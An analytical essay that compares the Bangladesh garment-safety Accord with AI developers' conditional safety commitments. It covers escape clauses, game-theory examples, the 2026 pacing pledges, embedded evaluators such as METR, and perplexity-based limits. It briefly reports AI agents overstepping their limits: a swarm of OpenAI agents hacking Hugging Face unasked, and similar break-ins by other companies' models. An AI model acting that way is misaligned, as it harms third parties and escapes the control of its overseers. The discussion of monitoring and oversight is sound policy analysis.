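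Factory owners paid for most of the repairs. In *Binding Power* (2018), Mark Anner of Pennsylvania State University found that the prices companies paid their Bangladeshi suppliers had dropped by about 13 percent since Rana Plaza. Prices fall for many reasons, but the drop makes it unlikely that companies were covering the cost of repairs through better terms. The companies' promise to make repairs affordable was much vaguer than their promise to insist on them, and an owner who complained about prices risked losing orders. Owners still face this problem with other costs, such as wages. After the minimum wage rose in November 2026, one owner told Ajker Patrika, in *Wages Up, Questions Remain*, that brands could buy in other countries if they did not want to pay more.

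The clothing companies could agree to strict safety rules partly because somebody else paid for most of the work. AI developers that agreed to a pause would each bear the cost of their own idle computers and delayed products.

### The Alliance

Gap and Walmart never signed the Accord. In May 2013, Gap offered to join if the only penalty for a breach was public expulsion from the agreement, which would have removed the unions' power to enforce an award in court. The unions refused. Two months later Gap, Walmart and other North American companies launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also ran for five years and eventually had 29 members. Some American companies, including PVH, stayed with the Accord.

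| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Companies and union federations | Companies |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Published inspection results | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for a factory that refused repairs | Loss of members' orders | Loss of members' orders |
| Who could bring a claim against a company | The unions, through arbitration | The Alliance itself, for unpaid contributions |
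| Repairs reported around the end of 2018 | About 90 percent | 93 percent |

The last row is only weak evidence that union enforcement made no difference. Several hundred factories supplied members of both groups, so each group's repair figures include some work that the other had also demanded. The Alliance's members may also have done more because campaigners were ready to point out where they fell short of the Accord. Companies also chose which group to join. Those that expected trouble meeting their duties had more reason to avoid the Accord, which had arbitration, though the two groups' members may also have differed in size, suppliers and fear of American lawsuits.

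There is better evidence that pressure from companies can work without unions. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau reports a randomised trial at 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. At some of them, the Alliance enforced a law that requires joint safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance rose and the committees became slightly more effective, with no loss of wages or jobs. The trial shows that a group of buyers can change what its suppliers do, but it does not test what happens when a buyer neglects its own duty, which the arbitration clause was meant to address.

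The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, while the Accord's members kept renewing their agreement. This fits the idea that unions with a contract to defend will press for its renewal, but two agreements are too few to establish it.

### Four agreements in a row

The Accord's fixed end date weakened restraint less than it would have in an agreement between rivals alone, because the unions could bring a claim over conduct even in the final months. The companies could still leave when each agreement expired, so the unions had to persuade them to sign again every few years.

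| Agreement | Start | Length | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | May 2013 | 5 years | |
| Second Accord | May 2018 | 3 years, plus a 3-month extension | Arbitration in The Hague, run by the Permanent Court of Arbitration |
| International Accord | September 2021 | 26 months | Could expand to other countries |
| International Accord, renewed | November 2023 | 3 years, then 3 more automatically | Separate agreements for each country |

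The Bangladeshi factory owners had no vote on the first steering committee and fought for more control. In 2019, after a long court case over whether the Accord could keep operating in the country, their association agreed to a transition of 281 working days. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020, and its board included owners as well as companies and unions, which gave the owners a share in running the body that inspects them. But the companies' contract with the unions remained separate, and the 2021 version kept the unions' power to take legal action, as The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* notes.

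According to the International Accord (2026), 300 companies had signed the international agreement by September 2026, more than had signed any earlier version. The part that covers Bangladesh has 248 signatories and expires on 31 December 2026. In April, the organisers said that hundreds of factories had not finished their repairs and that the parties were preparing to negotiate a renewal. By late November, they had not announced a renewal.

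A company can leave a sister agreement in Pakistan without breaching it by letting its membership lapse. Hugo Boss did this in January 2026, so the unions had no breach to take to arbitration. The Polish company LPP also let its membership lapse. Campaigners turned to publicity instead and protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London in April (FashionUnited, *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord*, 2026). In October, Hugo Boss announced that it would return in January 2027, and attributed the decision to talks with the organisers, other companies and suppliers (Textalks, *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027*, 2026).

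### What AI developers would need

The unions did not sell clothes, so they gained nothing when a brand saved money on safety, and they represented workers who might die if it did. A rival company, by contrast, may prefer to overlook a breach if it is planning one itself. The clothing companies also could not release each other from the contract early without the unions' consent.

AI developers could sign a similar contract with an outside body, but no obvious candidate has the unions' standing. The developers' employees know the most about what happens inside the companies, though many own shares that would lose value in a pause. Outside assessors who work inside the companies could do the safety inspector's job, but they would need a contractual right to bring claims to fill the unions' role.

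AI developers share only some of the conditions that helped the Accord. No AI accident has killed people on the scale of the Rana Plaza collapse. Like clothing brands, AI companies sell to consumers and care about their reputations. But a shopper can easily buy a shirt from another brand, whereas a business that has built its software around one developer's model may find it harder to switch.

The largest difference is that restraint would cost AI developers more than it cost the clothing companies. The 300 companies in the international agreement buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, or roughly $87 million each on average. Even the highest fee under the 2013 contract would be less than 1 percent of that average. The clothing companies also kept selling clothes while the factories made repairs. An AI developer could accept outside inspections and published results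 at a comparable cost, but a promise to stop training stronger models would risk its main source of future income. The settlement that one fashion brand paid would hardly deter a developer from breaking that promise.

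## AI company policies that depend on what rivals do

The clothing companies made their promises in a shared contract that the unions could enforce, but AI developers have mostly written their safety promises alone, in policies they can amend themselves. Some of these policies still tie a company's conduct to what its rivals do. In the earliest example, OpenAI promised to help a rival that was about to reach AGI first. Later clauses mostly set out when a company may do less because its rivals are doing less.

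### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made this promise because it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

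OpenAI's promise to work for a competitor's success goes further than a pause, because a company that pauses can resume later. It is also unusual among conditional commitments because it depends on the rival's progress and values, and does not require the rival to restrain itself or promise anything in return.

OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger for stepping aside might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge, so it would have to decide for itself whether the other project was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, though a rival would normally keep the relevant results secret. OpenAI could also avoid stepping aside if talks over an agreement failed. Elsewhere in the Charter, it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective.

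OpenAI's main rivals did not publish a matching promise, probably because they had little to gain from one. OpenAI had already made its promise without asking for anything in return. For a company that expected to finish second, a matching promise would also have meant offering to give up its business, which its investors might not have accepted.

Two companies that had both made the promise might also have disagreed about which should step aside. If each had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, each would meet the other's suggested trigger. The Charter's wording applies to a project that gets close first, but the companies might never agree on which one that was.

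In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a way to assist other organisations instead of racing them. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to help one project finish first. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise on 24 June 2026, but a rival could not safely rely on it.

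### The escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which match a model's protections to its capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

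The escape clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the policy, mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that has built one and kept it private. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

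OpenAI's leadership makes these decisions with advice from an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and oversight from a committee of the board. When the advisory group judges whether OpenAI's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions on lowering safeguards do not apply to this judgement, so a careless release by a rival could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the escape clause.

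This kind of baseline can rise one company at a time. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a less protected model from OpenAI would raise it to 11 percent. OpenAI might judge the extra percentage point too small to matter. A third company would then start from 11 percent and could make the same judgment about raising it to 12 percent.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less for society if only some developers use them. The company wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This wording is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no standard of proof for a rival's failure and no minimum level of protection for Google to keep.

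### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) began with a stricter rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with tougher requirements at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but could not meet the requirements for it. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, reasoning that a dangerous model from a rival would not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable.

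Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, also had an escape clause. The policy still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

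Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix contains three promises that depend on what competitors do.

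| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
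| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In February, Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the July version, the standard would be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. Neither promise to delay applies below that standard, but Anthropic still plans to keep certain protections whatever its rivals do.

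The promises also leave out a close race with a careless competitor, the case in which restraint would hurt Anthropic most. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic would not have a clear lead. The second requires evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong protections, so a single competitor without them would keep it from applying.

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company might pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the three promises and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases those promises do not cover. Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without violating the policy.

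#### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

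In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons.

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- The US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety rules.
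- Some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic chose to rewrite the policy openly. It could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

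A critic can object that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise would have mattered most. The company had put its ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost, but it removed the promise before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to be hardest to meet.

The new policy also requires more evidence to start a delay than to end one. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it may resume as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company makes both judgements itself. If it delayed with a six-month lead and decided that anything under four months was not significant, the policy would require it to use only two months of that lead for safety work.

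*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Many people still got the impression that Anthropic could not back out. If they were wrong, the change weakened the commitment less than they thought, but only because it was weaker to begin with.

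Breaking its scaling policy would mostly damage Anthropic's reputation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic addresses its legal requirements in separate documents and still calls the scaling policy voluntary. The board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. The company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so competitors might get no warning.

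### Waiting for restraint or starting with it

A developer can promise to restrain itself if its rival does, or to stop restraining itself if its rival does not. Under either promise, it matches its rival once it knows what the rival is doing. Until then, only the second promise commits it to restraint.

In the first table, two firms get 4 each if both restrain and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 6 and its restrained rival gets 0. In this example, the game repeats every month with those payoffs, and each firm copies what the other did the month before. A firm that makes the first promise races in the opening month because it has not yet seen its rival restrain, while a firm that makes the second promise restrains that month. Game theorists call the second rule tit for tat.

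| How the two firms begin | What follows | Average monthly payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait for the other to restrain | Both race every month | 2 |
| One waits, the other restrains | They take turns racing alone | 3 |
| Both restrain | Both restrain every month | 4 |

In the middle row, the firm that restrains first gets 0 in the opening month. The next month it races in response, while the other firm copies its earlier restraint. They keep swapping roles, so each gets 0 one month and 6 the next. Two firms that sincerely offer to restrain can race forever if each waits for proof that the other has restrained.

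OpenAI's escape clause works like the second promise, since OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it has rigorously confirmed that a rival lacks comparable ones. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors works like the first promise, since it begins only when Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. If neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards and Anthropic has no duty to delay on this ground. With better evidence, OpenAI might be allowed to relax its safeguards, and Anthropic might have to slow down.

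A firm that starts with restraint takes more risk than one that waits for proof. If its rival is secretly racing, the restrained firm gets 0, while a firm that waited gets 2. Starting with restraint makes sense only if the firm values later cooperation enough, or if it faces the second table's payoffs and trusts its rival.

### A chain reaction among three firms

An escape clause can set off another one if the first company's lower safeguards count as the failure that the second company's clause describes. Suppose three developers are all restraining themselves, with these clauses:

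- C may relax if any developer in the world releases an unprotected system.
- B may relax if either A or C does.
- A may relax only if both B and C do.

As in the earlier example with five developers, a firm that restrains itself loses 2.5 and makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every firm, including itself. A fourth company now releases an unprotected system. The table omits the harm from that release, which would lower all three firms' payoffs equally at every later stage.

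| Stage | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three restrain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C relaxes in response to the fourth company | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| B relaxes in response to C | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A relaxes in response to B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each firm gains 1.5 when it relaxes, because it saves 2.5 and loses only 1 in safety. But once all three have relaxed, each has 0 instead of 0.5, even though none has broken a promise. A had the strictest clause and would have kept restraining if C alone had relaxed, but B's clause let B relax once C had, which in turn let A relax.

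Under these clauses, a lapse by any one of the three companies eventually releases the other two. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of lapsing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A false report could have the same effect as a real lapse, so OpenAI has good reason to require rigorous confirmation.

The chain reaction can also deter a breach. Suppose no fourth company has released anything, and C is thinking of relaxing on its own. If B follows after one month and A after two, C gets 2 in the first month, 1 in the second and 0 after that. Continued restraint would give it 0.5 every month. C's total from relaxing is therefore higher for the first five months, equal after six and lower from then on. If A and B both respond after one month, the totals are equal after four. A firm that expects the contest to last for years would do better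 to keep restraining itself. But the clauses do not deter the fourth company if it does not care whether the other three restrain themselves.

OpenAI's conditions could limit the fall in safeguards but not prevent it. Suppose firms A, B and C each block 90 percent of dangerous requests, and C cuts its figure to 40 percent. If A and B had to stay more protective than any firm they were responding to, B could drop to 41 percent and A to 42. Both would still be more protective than C, but only slightly. The requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully might stop them sooner, but only if they considered the combined effect of their reductions.

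OpenAI's clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards when the rival improves. Developers could make any reduction expire after a month unless they confirmed that the rival still lacked protections. Under this rule, B in the example would have to return to its earlier standard once C did, and A would follow.

### The least careful firm and the empty promise

Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, the least careful company takes the lead. This fits the first payoff table, but it depends on the pause not affecting what the others do. There is some reason to doubt that, since Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. However, publishing a framework is a much smaller step than stopping work, so this does not show that they would have joined a pause.

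The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than those that would overtake it. Several companies may believe this about themselves. Each would then keep racing to stop the others from winning, and the others would cite it as a reason to continue. An outside assessor could test the claim by comparing the companies' protections, which no company can do fairly from its own records.

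Critics can answer that an escape clause removes the penalty that made the promise credible. Schelling's house buyer strengthened his position by betting that he would not pay more than $16,000. If the bet lapsed whenever the seller held out for more, the seller would hold out. A promise to put safety first has the same weakness if it lapses under competitive pressure, because that pressure is the main reason to break it.

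However, if a company promises to restrain itself whatever happens, a rival in the first table has no reason to do the same. The rival needs to expect that racing will end the other company's restraint, and an escape clause can create that expectation. The clause is therefore useful against a rival that can still change course, but it weakens a promise meant to control the company that makes it.

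Anthropic hoped its policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for training and launching new models, and would encourage competitors to match it. An escape clause undermines the first aim, because a team that is behind on a safeguard can point to a competitor's failure instead of finishing the work. The plans that Anthropic intends to carry out regardless of its rivals still put some pressure on staff, but they no longer include a general duty to pause.

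A company could keep the threat of relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival, but make the clause harder to use. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a reduction publicly slightly discourages using it, since the company would have to tell customers and governments that it was lowering its protections. A company could also promise several months' notice, which would give the rival time to fix the problem before anyone else relaxed their safeguards. It could let an independent assessor decide whether the rival had really failed, instead of deciding that itself.

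## The pacing pledges of 2026

In June 2026, a few months after removing the general promise to pause from its own policy, Anthropic called for a way for all the leading developers to slow down together. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development so that society and safety research could keep up. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thought such a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

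Anthropic pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one such agreement in 1987, which let inspectors from each country watch the other destroy its missiles. A developer that slows its research has nothing as visible to show inspectors.

Asking for an option to pause is weaker than making a conditional commitment to use it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

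### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of models. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

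He treated the attack as more than one company's failure. Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported break-ins by their own models between July and September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger systems. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that developers take the time they needed to make each model safe, without halting training, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so.

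His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These outside assessors check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
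3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, whatever its rivals did. It could not take the other two steps alone. Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise about pacing. That is a good reason to start with them, because developers that wait for proof of each other's restraint need somebody to supply it. But Anthropic could let evaluators in and still train new models as fast as before.

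According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, also supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call.

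Supporting a slower pace in general commits a company to nothing. Altman's pledge at least described something that outsiders could later look for.

### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had Anthropic computers, office space and access to the company's internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture. Staff may otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

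METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also planning a middle tier of evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

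The evaluators' independence is open to question because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but the companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for both research and evaluations.

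Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with what Anthropic produces, and suggested judging the company by whether it adds evaluators as its models improve.

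#### METR's November findings

The most detailed outside check so far is a separate METR review, which Anthropic and METR set up before Amodei's September essay. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

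METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR also listed reasons why its finding of a doubling might be wrong. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

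Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR had access to models that Anthropic had not yet released, and by adding them it reached 1.9 on the company's index of benchmarks. One of these models finished training in August or September and another in September or October, so Anthropic was completing new models around the time its chief executive called for a slower pace. His September promise did not forbid this, but a reader of the essay might not have expected it.

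METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the best evidence so far that outside reviewers can correct what a company reports about itself.

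Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

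A rival deciding whether to join a slowdown needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but it might not need details of how Anthropic trains its models. METR could report on compliance without revealing those details. The Swiss company Fides provided a similar service to several European cartels, but every cartel member reported to it. Evaluators inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but they give Anthropic no information about OpenAI.

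The findings may also affect the promises in Anthropic's scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they showed that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate is close to the doubling in speed that would help trigger the policy's two promises to delay, but its range leaves open whether Anthropic has reached that doubling. Even if Cotra is right, Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had the required evidence about its competitors. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

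### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic's next pledge did affect its training schedule. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would postpone pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models.

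Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. The delay is small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. If the company now makes two years of progress in a year, measured at its earlier pace, it would still make about 1.8 years of progress with a complete six-week halt. Progress did not stop completely, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. It was also improving its training data, so the model it starts in January could turn out stronger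 than the one it would have started in November.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which gives its staff time to examine the model first. The progress lost depends on how much better the new model is. If it would let researchers work 20 percent faster than they do with the old one, the wait sets them back about 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when a new model is a large step forward, which is also when a hasty start would be most dangerous.

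Neither measure depends on what rivals do. Anthropic did not offer to extend the delay if they joined or reserve the right to shorten it if they raced ahead.

#### The law that Amodei wants

In the same essay, Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. The legislation would let regulators block a model's release, and also stop a company from training it or using it internally if they considered the risk unacceptable.

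Dario Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points. Such a law would penalize defection and also bind developers that refused to make any promise.

Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had asked for the option of a temporary pause. Wanting that option is compatible with not wanting to pause now, but anyone who had hoped Anthropic would lead a joint pause had reason to be disappointed. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise depends on Anthropic's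 own beliefs, so outsiders cannot tell when it should take effect.

### OpenAI's search for a common limit

OpenAI published its own statement on 30 November, proposing "evolving limits" on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. Developers could raise the limits as human abilities and their own safety methods improved, but would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

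OpenAI also complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It gave the example of its own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The statement does not quantify that cost or indicate whether the pause has ended. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left OpenAI to judge for itself when it had met that condition.

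A common limit needs a common measure of capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a passage has *N* tokens and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*₁ in the first position, *p*₂ in the second, and so on. Then

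log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, with *n* = *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki reported how OpenAI's models scored on a collection of the company's own computer code.

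| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first have to invent a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Unlike a limit on computing power, a perplexity limit would also account for improvements in methods. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee using the name Tenobrus, who credited better methods with a large part of the recent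 acceleration.

#### Why the scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 80 for each. If the first model reads the passage as 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second reads it as 80 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models, but here it comes entirely from how the text was divided. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

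The choice of test is a harder problem. OpenAI tests its models on private code. If it shared the code with its rivals, they could train on it and greatly inflate their scores. A neutral body could test every model on a secret collection of text, but companies whose models had trained on similar material would still have an advantage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said different companies' scores were not directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty but believes companies can get around it if they agree to be open.

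Perplexity also does not capture improvements that developers make after pre-training. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI built it almost three years later and it could do far more. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Developers at the limit could move their researchers to post-training and keep improving their models without breaking the agreement, much as the American sugar refiners found ways around their cartel's rules.

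Negotiators could not tell how large a step they were allowing, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of a model's avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

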